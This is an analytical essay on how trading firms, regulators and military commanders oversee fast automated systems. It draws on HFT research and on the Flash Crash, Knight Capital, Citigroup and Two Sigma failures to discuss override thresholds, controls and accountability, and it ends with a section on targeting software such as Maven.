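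US rules linking trading venues made it easy to bypass the remaining human traders. Under Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, venues could ignore a displayed price unless a computer could trade against it immediately. Electronic trading no longer had to pause while someone on the NYSE floor considered an order, and in five years the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 80% to just over 20%. When the same share trades on many venues, a trade on one can make the price on another out of date, and no person can watch them all. The future of Regulation NMS was unsettled in 2026, according to Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026).

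A pension fund that wants 100,000 shares will push up the price if it tries to buy them all at once. Its broker used to work through such an order by telephone or on the exchange floor, but doing that across dozens of fast trading venues requires an execution algorithm. This software splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market over time.

Market makers had to automate their quotes once other traders used software to find stale ones. An HFT market maker told MacKenzie that the firm's need for speed was "almost without exception defensive in nature". These changes overlapped, and some firms were quoting automatically on Island years before Regulation NMS. But each change let traders with faster software profit from anyone who still did the next task by hand.

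Risk checks had to be automated too, because a supervisor who approved every order would be too slow to compete, and one who watched a running total might react too late. Suppose a faulty algorithm makes 1,000 trades a second, each for 100 shares, and loses 4 cents a share. It loses $4,000 a second, or $120,000 if a supervisor takes half a minute to notice and stop it. An automatic loss limit of $20,000 would stop it after five seconds, and the supervisor now uses judgement to choose that limit.

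Nobody planned this sequence, according to MacKenzie. Island's main programmer designed the system for people trading by hand, and there is no evidence that the SEC meant to promote HFT. In the 1970s reformers had proposed a single national order book, which would have prevented races between venues. The SEC hesitated, partly because the plan threatened the NYSE and the regional exchanges. Exchanges competing for business and regulators trying to increase competition therefore helped set the pace that can leave a trader no time to check an order.

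### Races worth about two pounds each

Researchers had struggled to measure these races because an order book records only the winner. If five firms try to buy at a stale price and one succeeds, the book does not show the other four attempts. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2022) instead used the messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

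Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly later, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead.

The average race was worth about £2, and one at the 90th percentile about £7. In about a fifth of races, the winner's trade would have shown a loss at prices one second later. Yet races made up 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that they are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of the races in the study. These firms did about 80% of the buying and selling at stale prices but had posted only 42% of those prices, so much of their gain came from slower firms.

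A manager who stopped to check one of these trades would lose it. Such speed is needed partly because exchanges handle messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so even a microsecond's lead can decide who trades. Budish and the economists Cramton and Shim had earlier proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short period, say a tenth of a second, and then matches them together at a single price. Arriving five microseconds before a rival would then rarely matter. People would still be too slow to take part by hand, but firms would have more time to run checks before sending an order.

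### What managers still control

Managers in trading firms kept the decisions that could wait. They still choose the strategies, set limits on orders and losses, approve new code and decide when to stop the system. The best description of this work comes from a study for the UK government's Foresight project on computer trading. *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012) draws on interviews with 14 senior people, most of them in firms with a clear UK presence.

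One interviewee called the firm's traders "anti-traders", because their main job was to wind down positions when a system failed or the market behaved strangely. Another described traders constantly adjusting how much weight the software gave to each input. An interviewee from one of the larger firms said the biggest constraint on new software was the number of days people needed to test it, not money.

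Managers can still override the software, but they stop the whole system instead of a single trade. The override threshold applies here too. Suppose stopping a working system costs the firm $10,000 in lost trading, while leaving a faulty one running costs $990,000. The manager should stop the system if there is more than a 1% chance that something is wrong (10,000 / (10,000 + 990,000)). A manager who waits for proof is deferring far too much, although the same manager would be right never to override an ordinary trade.

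A market maker that stops trading by cancelling its orders still owns whatever it has bought, and may have to sell into a falling market. The software may also have withdrawn before anyone steps in. One Foresight interviewee said that if news moved the market by 2% or 3%, the model's confidence in its forecasts would fall and the firm's software would sell what it held. The people who set that rule had decided in advance when the firm would leave the market.

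### How well staff understand their algorithms

MacKenzie's interviews suggest that the people who build trading algorithms understand their basic logic well. Most of the algorithms predicted the next price using what was in effect a simple equation, which combined a few kinds of signal, such as a move in futures prices or a surplus of buyers in the order book. Traders kept the details secret but could explain why a jump in Chicago futures prices should make their software cancel an order. One had written the code for combining several exchanges' order books just a week before the interview.

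A firm may have few people who understand the whole system. A Foresight interviewee said that each researcher knew only the models they had worked on, and that only one or two people could see everything. The firm limited what people knew so that nobody who left could copy the business. As a result, a manager may approve a change without being able to see how it interacts with the rest of the code.

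Understanding seems to be weaker among people who buy their algorithms. One interviewee asked the head of trading at a fund about its slippage, the difference between the expected and actual cost of a trade. The head of trading said zero, then hesitantly said one basis point (a hundredth of a percent). The interviewee concluded that most fund managers had no idea about such things. This story is second-hand, and the interviewee had an interest in looking expert, but Beunza and colleagues also heard that smaller brokers were increasingly using algorithms developed by larger firms.

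Even someone who knows every line of an algorithm's code can't fully predict what it will do, because that depends on other firms' algorithms. Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016), in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, their introduction to a collection of studies, argue that HFT operators often lose control of their own tools. They ask how someone can accept responsibility for an act that takes place where they have no access. But they also think it goes too far to hold fairly simple algorithms responsible. Since 2013, German law has required firms to label each algorithmic order with the program that produced it, a rule Nathan Coombs studied in *What is an algorithm?* (2016). The label lets an investigator identify the program behind an order, but doesn't explain why the program placed it.

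These interviews are now old, and trading firms have changed. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* describes firms competing for the computing power that machine learning requires, and training their own language models to find useful patterns in messy data such as satellite images. The people who run such models may find them harder to explain than the equations MacKenzie heard about. The interviewees were also people willing to talk to researchers, most of them senior, so their accounts can't show how well a typical employee understood the software.

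### Whether the results justify following the software

A trading algorithm can make money reliably by winning slightly more than half its trades, if it makes enough of them. Aquilina and colleagues cite a statement by the head of Virtu, an HFT firm, that 51% to 52% of its trades were profitable. Suppose each trade wins or loses $1, independently of the others, and the algorithm wins 51.5% of the time. Over 100 trades it should make $3, but luck can easily move that by $10 either way, so it will lose money about a third of the time. Over 10,000 trades it should make $300, and luck will typically move that by only about $100 either way, so a loss is very unlikely.

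A manager who overrules the software after a few bad trades is mostly reacting to chance. The record over thousands of trades is the evidence that matters, and a high-frequency trading firm can collect it in a day, whereas a bank may wait years to find out which of its loans were good. However, losing trades are not always independent, because one fault or unusual event can affect all of them at once.

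Citadel Securities, one of the largest firms, made over $15 billion in net trading revenue in the first nine months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025, its previous record year (星島日報, *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元*, 2026). Its rival Hudson River Trading made a record $11.4 billion in the second quarter (东方财富网, *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元*, 2026). These figures are revenue rather than profit, and both firms also use slower strategies.

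Market conditions also helped. Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, attributes the firms' success to choppy markets without a strong trend. In such markets, market makers tend to buy dips and sell rallies, but they lose money when prices keep moving in one direction. Looking only at today's successful firms leaves out those that failed. In 2011 a Foresight interviewee said most HFT firms had been unsuccessful over the previous five years. Another firm made little money from HFT but continued because the data were useful for its slower trading.

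There is good evidence that automation made trading cheaper for investors. Aquilina and colleagues describe clear improvements in trading costs as computers replaced people, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, so much of the gain came before firms were racing over microseconds. They estimate that these races act like a tax of about half a basis point on trading, or 50p on £10,000, and that ending them would cut the cost of an immediate trade by 17%. These estimates come from nine weeks of 2015 London data, but they suggest that investors could keep most of the benefits of automation without the races.

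Less popular shares may have benefited less. In March 2026 the median spread was 7.7 basis points for companies in the S&P 500 but 25.5 for those in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, according to Virtu (2026). Smaller companies' shares have always been more expensive to trade, so this gap alone is weak evidence about HFT. But the one Foresight interviewee who didn't trade by computer complained that algorithms served only the 200 or so busiest shares, and that the brokers who knew the rest had lost their jobs.

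Evidence on stability is more divided. After the sudden US market crash of May 2010, regulators concluded that fast algorithms had worsened the fall, while other researchers credited HFT with the quick recovery, as Lange and colleagues note. In *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (International Banker, 2026), the finance professor Gbenga Ibikunle says that sudden crashes now happen regularly. A firm whose model sells its holdings and leaves the market after a 3% fall may be protecting itself sensibly, but if many firms use similar rules, other investors will find few buyers when they most need them.

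The software's accuracy therefore gives an HFT manager a strong reason to leave ordinary trades to it, but a much weaker reason to leave it running in conditions that are new to it. The volume of messages makes close supervision even harder. The NYSE recently processed more than a trillion messages in a single day, for the third time in its history (Basar, 2026, *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*). Spread evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour trading session, that would be about 43 million messages a second.

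### Do HFT managers want cover?

Blame avoidance is a weak explanation for deference to algorithms in firms that trade their own money. Unlike a bank that wrongly refuses a loan, an HFT firm whose software makes bad trades loses money and can see the loss the same day, so its owners gain nothing by blaming the algorithm.

The history of HFT also suggests that competition drove automation more than managers' wish to protect themselves from blame did. MacKenzie found that small new firms led the way, while the NYSE and Nasdaq's market makers changed only when they were losing business. Large organisations with many layers of management should have been keen to start if managers had automated to protect themselves. Nasdaq's dealers would also have welcomed faster systems if they had wanted an excuse to hand over their decisions, but they hated the "bandits" who traded against their out-of-date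 prices, and some even made death threats.

Marti and colleagues note that regulators at first welcomed trading algorithms because human market makers had secretly agreed on prices, and algorithms left an explicit record. Price fixing by telephone was easier to hide than price fixing by a firm whose every order is timestamped to the microsecond.

Employees could still be deferring to the system to avoid blame. A trader who stops it and misses a profitable hour may be blamed more than one who lets it run and loses the same amount. When each person knows only part of the code, everyone could also claim that the fault lay in someone else's part. The interview studies don't show that this happens, but the researchers mostly asked about technology and trading, and people rarely volunteer that they are protecting themselves. An investigator could look at how a firm treated the last few people who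 stopped a system unnecessarily.

HFT can also leave outsiders with no one to answer for their losses, even if nobody intended that. When several firms' algorithms react to one another and a pension fund sells at a terrible price, each firm can truthfully say that its software worked as designed. Dan Davies would call this an accountability sink, but speed and competition are enough to explain how it arose.

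### Fund traders and the average price

Blame avoidance is more plausible among people who trade for investment funds, because the savers bear the losses. These traders often use an execution algorithm that aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of all the shares traded in a period, weighted by the number traded at each price. Some employers judge their traders against the same price.

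Suppose 600,000 shares of a company change hands at $10.00 in the morning and 400,000 at $10.50 in the afternoon. The VWAP is

(600,000 × $10.00 + 400,000 × $10.50) / 1,000,000 = $10.20.

A trader has to buy 100,000 shares for a fund that day. A VWAP algorithm buys 60,000 in the morning and 40,000 in the afternoon, and so pays exactly $10.20 on average. If the trader expects the price to rise and buys everything in the morning, the fund saves $20,000. But if the afternoon price falls to $9.50 instead, the VWAP is $9.80 and the trader has paid $20,000 too much compared with the benchmark. (The example ignores the effect of the larger morning order on the price.)

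A missed saving and a failed override cost the fund the same amount, so the fund is better off if the trader overrides the algorithm and buys early whenever the chance of a price rise is above 50%. The trader's own threshold may be much higher. Following the algorithm always matches the benchmark, so the trader's review shows a failed override as a $20,000 loss but never shows a missed saving. If the employer gives no credit for beating the benchmark, the trader never has a personal reason to override. If it gives half as much credit for a gain as blame for an equal loss, the trader's threshold is 67%.

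The benchmark can also hide the cost of the order's own effect on the price. If the fund's buying keeps the price 10 cents higher all day, both the VWAP and the fund's average price rise by 10 cents. The fund pays $10,000 more, but the trader still appears to have matched the market exactly. Other traders may add to that cost by buying ahead of the order. An HFT interviewee told MacKenzie that execution algorithms were extremely predictable because they had to finish a large order in a limited time. Some HFT traders denied that their own firms bought ahead of such orders, but acknowledged that it was possible.

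There is little direct evidence that fund traders choose these algorithms for protection. The closest comes from a Foresight interviewee whose firm supplied certified algorithms to smaller brokers. The interviewee said the brokers could tell their clients that they "have comfort using" the firm's algorithms. A certificate from a well-known firm is useful to a broker who later has to explain a bad result. But this is the seller's account, and the brokers may simply have wanted reliable software that they couldn't afford to build.

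Traders also have good reasons to use a VWAP algorithm. It spreads a large order over the day, which usually moves the price less than buying all at once, and frees the trader to concentrate on difficult orders. Most traders can't predict whether a share will rise by the afternoon, so following the average is often the right choice for the fund as well.

A fund could learn more from its own records by comparing orders that count towards a trader's review with similar orders that don't. If traders use their own judgement and get better prices on the uncounted orders, but switch to the VWAP algorithm for the counted ones, the benchmark is probably protecting them at the savers' expense. The fund would need to measure both groups against the market price when each order reached the trader, because the fund's own buying moves the VWAP but not that earlier price.

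## Who answered when trading algorithms failed

On 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of S&P 500 future, to protect its shares against a falling market. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company used an execution algorithm to sell them. US share prices soon collapsed, then largely recovered, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Min and Borch (2022) write in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that market values fell by $1 trillion in less than half an hour, with most of the losses in under five minutes.

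Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, investigated the crash together and published their main findings in September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The fund had told the algorithm to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains.

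That instruction made the algorithm sell faster when trading volume rose. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though no new buyer wants to keep the contracts. HFT firms at first bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold, less than 5% of the fund's order. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings.

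The fund had handled a similar sale more carefully before. According to the regulators, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that also accounted for price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

Staff at the fund could have cancelled the order, but the algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The Chicago exchange's software had paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. The regulators traced the orders but not the motives behind them, so we can't tell from their findings whether the fund's staff trusted the algorithm, reacted too slowly or wanted protection from blame.

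The importance of the fund's order is also disputed. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader working from his parents' suburban home, with helping to cause the crash. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that these orders made up about 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market that day. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, the law professor Yesha Yadav (2016) doubts that such a small trader could have caused the crash alone, and cites Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who dispute the prosecutors' account of the cause.

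Both explanations could be partly right, since a huge sale and fake sell orders would push the price in the same direction. But they place responsibility on different parties. The fund placed a genuine order with poor settings, while prosecutors accused Sarao of deceit.

### Old code at Knight Capital

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading, for its customers and for itself. On 1 August its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, began making trades nobody had asked for, turning 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), slightly more than the $440 million it first announced.

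The fault began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

| Date | What happened | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers | A rule for handling unused code |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete | A retest of the old code |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg | A second technician's check |
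| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" | An alert that someone had to act on |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server kept sending orders that customers' requests no longer justified | An automatic limit |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made those run Power Peg too | A procedure for disconnecting the router |

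Nobody weighed up the emails and rejected them. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

At the opening, though, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average rate these positions grew, the router would have passed a $2 million limit in under a second.

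Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to produce live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Managers changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't look more broadly at whether other systems could send wrong orders.

If a 1% chance of a serious fault justifies stopping a trading system, a huge position that nobody could explain was more than enough reason to stop Knight's. But Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a system, and they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. Confusion explains the delay well enough, because the account held positions from several sources and staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Some may have feared blame for an unnecessary shutdown, but the SEC's findings contain no sign of this.

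### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading arm had many of the automatic limits that Knight lacked, and on 2 May 2022 they stopped most of a far larger mistake. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

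The trader did check the amount, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. But the box the trader looked at needed an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and the box showed −58,000,000, about what the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other boxes showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large UK financial firms, counted 65 that a trader couldn't override. The trader dismissed the others with one click, then clicked "OK" on another box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

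Automatic checks stopped $255 billion of the basket before trading and suspended another $163 billion during it. An execution algorithm was also spreading the orders over the day. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. That was 24 times the intended amount but only 0.3% of the basket. As the orders went out, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The bank lost $48 million.

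In the first error, the trader relied on one number on the screen over several correct ones, which looks like automation bias. Dismissing the warnings looks like the opposite, but the bank's traders were used to dismissing them. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) recounts that after a smaller error on one of the bank's trading desks in November 2020, a trader said the same pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

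A warning that is nearly always a false alarm can still be worth reading. If one in 10,000 of these pop-ups signals a $48 million mistake, and reading it properly would always catch the mistake, then reading each one is worth $4,800 to the bank on average, far more than a few minutes of a trader's time. But the trader loses those minutes on every order, while the bank bears almost all of the loss from the rare mistake. The software made the problem worse by letting traders override hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them.

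Two teams could also have caught the error. The team that usually monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market was falling, that desk was phoning other traders and checking the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the orders had stopped. The trader found the mistake first, after noticing an unexpected and growing position in another system.

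Managers had known about related weaknesses for almost two years. In August 2020, internal auditors reported that nobody monitored traders' overrides of warnings in this system, and that wrong orders might disrupt the market as a result. That November, the PRA told the bank it had too few preventive controls, and it criticised the bank's controls again in November 2021 and January 2022. The PRA acknowledges that the bank fixed a significant majority of the issues its own auditors and compliance staff had raised.

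The most important missing control was a block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. London added one 11 days after the error, so technical difficulty probably didn't cause the delay.

### Known weaknesses at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses computer models to choose securities for its clients, had problems with its models but no visible breakdown. The SEC (2025) found that employees had identified weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. Modellers could change settings that the models relied on even after the firm had approved the models.

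In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, a model developer at Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. It alleges that the altered models largely copied other models' forecasts, while Wu presented their forecasts as new and received millions of dollars in extra compensation from Two Sigma. According to the SEC, the changes led the firm to trade in amounts it hadn't intended and cost some clients at least $165 million. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive in September 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

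Employees had therefore known about the weaknesses for more than two and a half years before the alleged tampering began. Staff who followed the models' forecasts had little reason to doubt them, because a copied forecast can look as plausible as an original one. Those who could have restricted access to the settings were best placed to prevent the harm, and overruling individual trades would have achieved little.

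### Rules that attach people to systems

Regulators can't expect a person to approve every order, so they hold people responsible for the controls around the software. The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the crash. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, whether the brokers trade for customers or for themselves. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

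In March 2012, less than five months before the router failed, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements.

The reviews behind those signatures had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so better wording wouldn't have saved Knight. The compliance department's first assessment had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. A chief executive might have learned more by asking to see an automatic limit stop a test order than by collecting eight signatures. After the case, WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to examine both the wording of their certificates and the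 strength of their controls.

EU law is more detailed. RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018, requires firms to test trading algorithms away from live markets. A person chosen by senior management must authorise their release. Firms must also limit the price, size and number of orders, monitor trading in real time and have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must assess their own compliance every year. The risk department writes a report, the internal auditors, if the firm has any, check it, and senior management approves it.

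The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the FCA has its own chapter of rules on algorithmic trading, which Citigroup breached. A kill switch helps only after somebody notices a problem. Citigroup's trader took about 11 minutes to notice the error and another three and a half, with several attempts, to cancel the orders. Automatic limits had stopped more than half of the basket before any of it reached the market.

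UK firms must also certify, at least once a year, that certain staff are fit for their jobs. These include anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm or a major change to one, and anyone who decides whether it still complies with the rules. Certification helps an investigator identify whom to question first, but the person responsible for a failure may not be among those certified. At Citigroup, the order-entry software and the monitoring failed, while the execution algorithm worked as the bank expected. Whoever had approved the algorithm might have had no control over the parts that failed.

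The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives some idea of how firms apply RTS 6. The regulator read the self-assessments of ten firms that trade with their own money and met their staff, according to Reed Smith's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Katten's *FCA findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls* explains that self-assessments had improved since 2018, but several lacked detail, relied on outdated policies or left out parts of RTS 6. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) adds that compliance departments' oversight was inconsistent.

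Ten firms are too few to measure how common these faults are, but the faults resemble Knight's because a senior manager can sincerely approve a report that leaves out the most dangerous system. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator followed up with attestations from two of the firms, which are formal assurances that a firm will make the required improvements.

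The review created no new duties. In March 2026 the FCA's *CP26/8* proposed removing private persons' right to sue over breaches of more chapters of its market rules, which cover how trading in existing securities operates. If the FCA goes ahead, enforcing those chapters will depend more on the regulator.

### Where the penalties fell

| Case | Trading loss or repayment | Penalty on the firm | Public action against individuals |
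|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 crash | No published figure for the fund | None known for the fund | Criminal conviction of Sarao |
| Knight Capital | More than $460 million lost | $12 million | None known |
| Citigroup | $48 million lost | £61.6 million | None known |
| Two Sigma | $165 million repaid to clients | $90 million | Civil and criminal charges against Wu |

Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a US judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. He and Wu were both accused of deliberate deceit. No manager is known to have been publicly penalized for choosing a poor setting, postponing a repair or leaving a limit unenforced.

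Knight paid a penalty of less than 3% of its trading loss in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The loss weakened the firm, and a competitor soon acquired it. Citigroup's two fines exceeded its trading loss, even after each regulator gave a 30% discount for settling. Part of Two Sigma's $90 million in penalties was for a separate breach of whistleblower protections rather than for neglecting its models.

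Shareholders and other owners bear these costs first. A fine makes it more expensive for the firm to leave a faulty system running, but it changes a manager's incentives only if the firm responds through pay, promotion or dismissal. The firms may have disciplined managers privately, which regulators' orders rarely record. If they didn't, managers had little need to blame the software, because they faced no personal penalty for neglecting it.

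There are reasons not to punish individuals after a failure like Knight's. The technician who missed a server was the easiest person to blame but had no say over the missing limits or the code left in place since 2003, so punishing them would have made them a moral crumple zone. Min and Borch also describe how organisations with good safety records encourage staff to report small errors before they become large ones. Staff will report fewer mistakes if they expect to be punished for every one.

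Those reasons are weaker in Citigroup's case. Its auditors had reported the problem in writing, and regulators had repeatedly asked for better controls. An investigator could ask who received the August 2020 audit report, who had the budget and authority to act on it, and why London lacked a block that New York had used for years. Regulators named no such manager in their published notices. Responsibility may have been spread across several departments, but the problem was eventually fixed quickly, which suggests that somebody could have ordered the repair earlier.

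### When a firm can't pay for the harm

Even a regulator determined to punish a firm can't collect more money than the firm has. Yadav argues that trading firms can easily create risks larger than they can set money aside for or pay for afterwards. Programmers have to write instructions before they know what the market will do, so some errors are unavoidable. Simple algorithms are more predictable but earn little, while complex ones can respond wrongly to events in more ways. When an algorithm makes an error, other firms' software reacts to the resulting prices within moments and spreads the error.

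Each of the usual legal standards is weak when a trading algorithm fails. To prove fraud, prosecutors must show intent, and an accident involves none. Negligence covers only unreasonable conduct, but a reasonably careful firm can still cause a crash. Strict liability would make a firm pay regardless of fault, but the firm could pay only as much as it had.

The last problem also gives a firm less reason to prevent accidents. Let p be the chance of a failure, H the harm to others and A the firm's assets. A control that prevents the failure is worth up to p × H to society. The firm can't lose more than it has, so if H is greater than A, the control is worth only p × A to the firm. Suppose a firm with $400 million has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The control is worth up to $20 million to society, but only $4 million to the firm.

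The Knight case partly supports the argument. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and prices moved by over 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices. Knight's loss was enough to ruin it, so little would have been left to pay outsiders if they had won large claims. But some traders got better prices because of the error and gained much of what Knight lost. The net harm to outsiders was therefore probably much smaller than the price movements suggest.

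Marti and colleagues are more optimistic. They used newspaper articles, congressional hearings and interviews to study how people in US markets responded to HFT between 2009 and 2016. They found that three layers of constraint developed: shared expectations about fair treatment, formal rules, and changes in trading practice. Each layer helped people build the next. Together, the layers let HFT continue while limiting its potential harm, although nobody fully understood the algorithms.

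This is a good account of how the constraints arose, but it can't show how many crashes would have happened without them. Knight failed a year after the Market Access Rule began to apply, because it hadn't followed the rule. The Citigroup case is better evidence that controls limit harm, since its controls stopped hundreds of billions of dollars of mistaken orders even though the most important block was missing.

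Restricting HFT also wouldn't have prevented these four failures, which began with a mutual fund's execution algorithm, a router for customers' orders, a bank's order-entry screen and an investment firm's forecasting models. HFT firms helped to spread the 2010 fall, but no HFT strategy started any of the four failures. Rules aimed only at the fastest traders would therefore miss much of the risk.

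Min and Borch, drawing on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm, argue that careful risk management can make individual firms safer but, under some conditions, make the whole market less stable. For example, a firm can protect itself by leaving a falling market, but many firms withdrew at once during the 2010 crash, which made it worse. The exchange's five-second pause had a different effect because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

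## Military commanders and the targets a system proposes

Armed forces have used software in decisions to fire since at least the early 1970s, when the United States briefly deployed Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once an operator gave permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. The basic problem for commanders who use such systems, as for managers of trading firms, is that the software works faster than anyone can check it. But some military decisions can wait for a check, and a mistaken strike can't be undone with a fine or refund.

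### From a detected object to a strike

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, divides the kill chain into four steps for Patriot in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System software in the same steps when attacking vehicles and buildings on the ground.

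| Step | Question | With Patriot | With Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | What is it? | Radar detects and classifies an object in the air | Computer vision picks out objects in images and video |
| Orient | Is it hostile, and a valid target? | The crew adds outside information and applies the rules of engagement | Software combines drone, radar, satellite and text data for staff to assess |
| Decide | Attack it? | In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorise the shot. In automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it | A commander approves or rejects the strike |
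| Act | | The missile flies to the target, and the crew can still abort it | A unit fires the weapon |

Software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, recounts that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside.

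### When approval becomes a formality

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped with the first day's strikes. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate shows how much checking a headquarters would need, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because staff can prepare a list long before a war starts and work on many targets at once.

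If 20 officers each work 12 hours a day and receive 1,000 proposed targets a day between them, they have about 14 minutes for each target. If a proper check takes two hours, because someone has to find a recent image and work out who uses the building, the officers can check at most 120 targets and can only glance at the other 880.

The number of errors the officers find depends heavily on which 120 proposals they check. Suppose one building in 100 changes its use each year, and 900 of the proposals rest on year-old information and 100 on information ten years old. About 9 of the newer proposals and 10 of the older ones will then be wrong. If the officers pick at random, they will find two or three of these 19 errors, but if they start with the oldest information, they will find about ten.

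The override threshold leads to a similar conclusion. If wrongly hitting a school is 50 times as bad as leaving a real military building standing for another day, a commander should hold off whenever the chance that the target is wrong exceeds 2% (1 / (1 + 50)). Proposals based on year-old information have a 1% chance of error, so the commander could approve them. For proposals based on ten-year-old information, the chance is nearly 10%, and the commander should refuse them all until somebody has checked them.

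The time pressure in this example comes from the commander's own schedule, since a building will still be there tomorrow. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials said that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. When a commander sets the number of strikes first and then the number of reviewers, those choices limit how carefully the reviewers can check each target.

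An air-defence crew cannot safely wait for a better picture, because if the object on its radar is an incoming missile, the delay could kill them.

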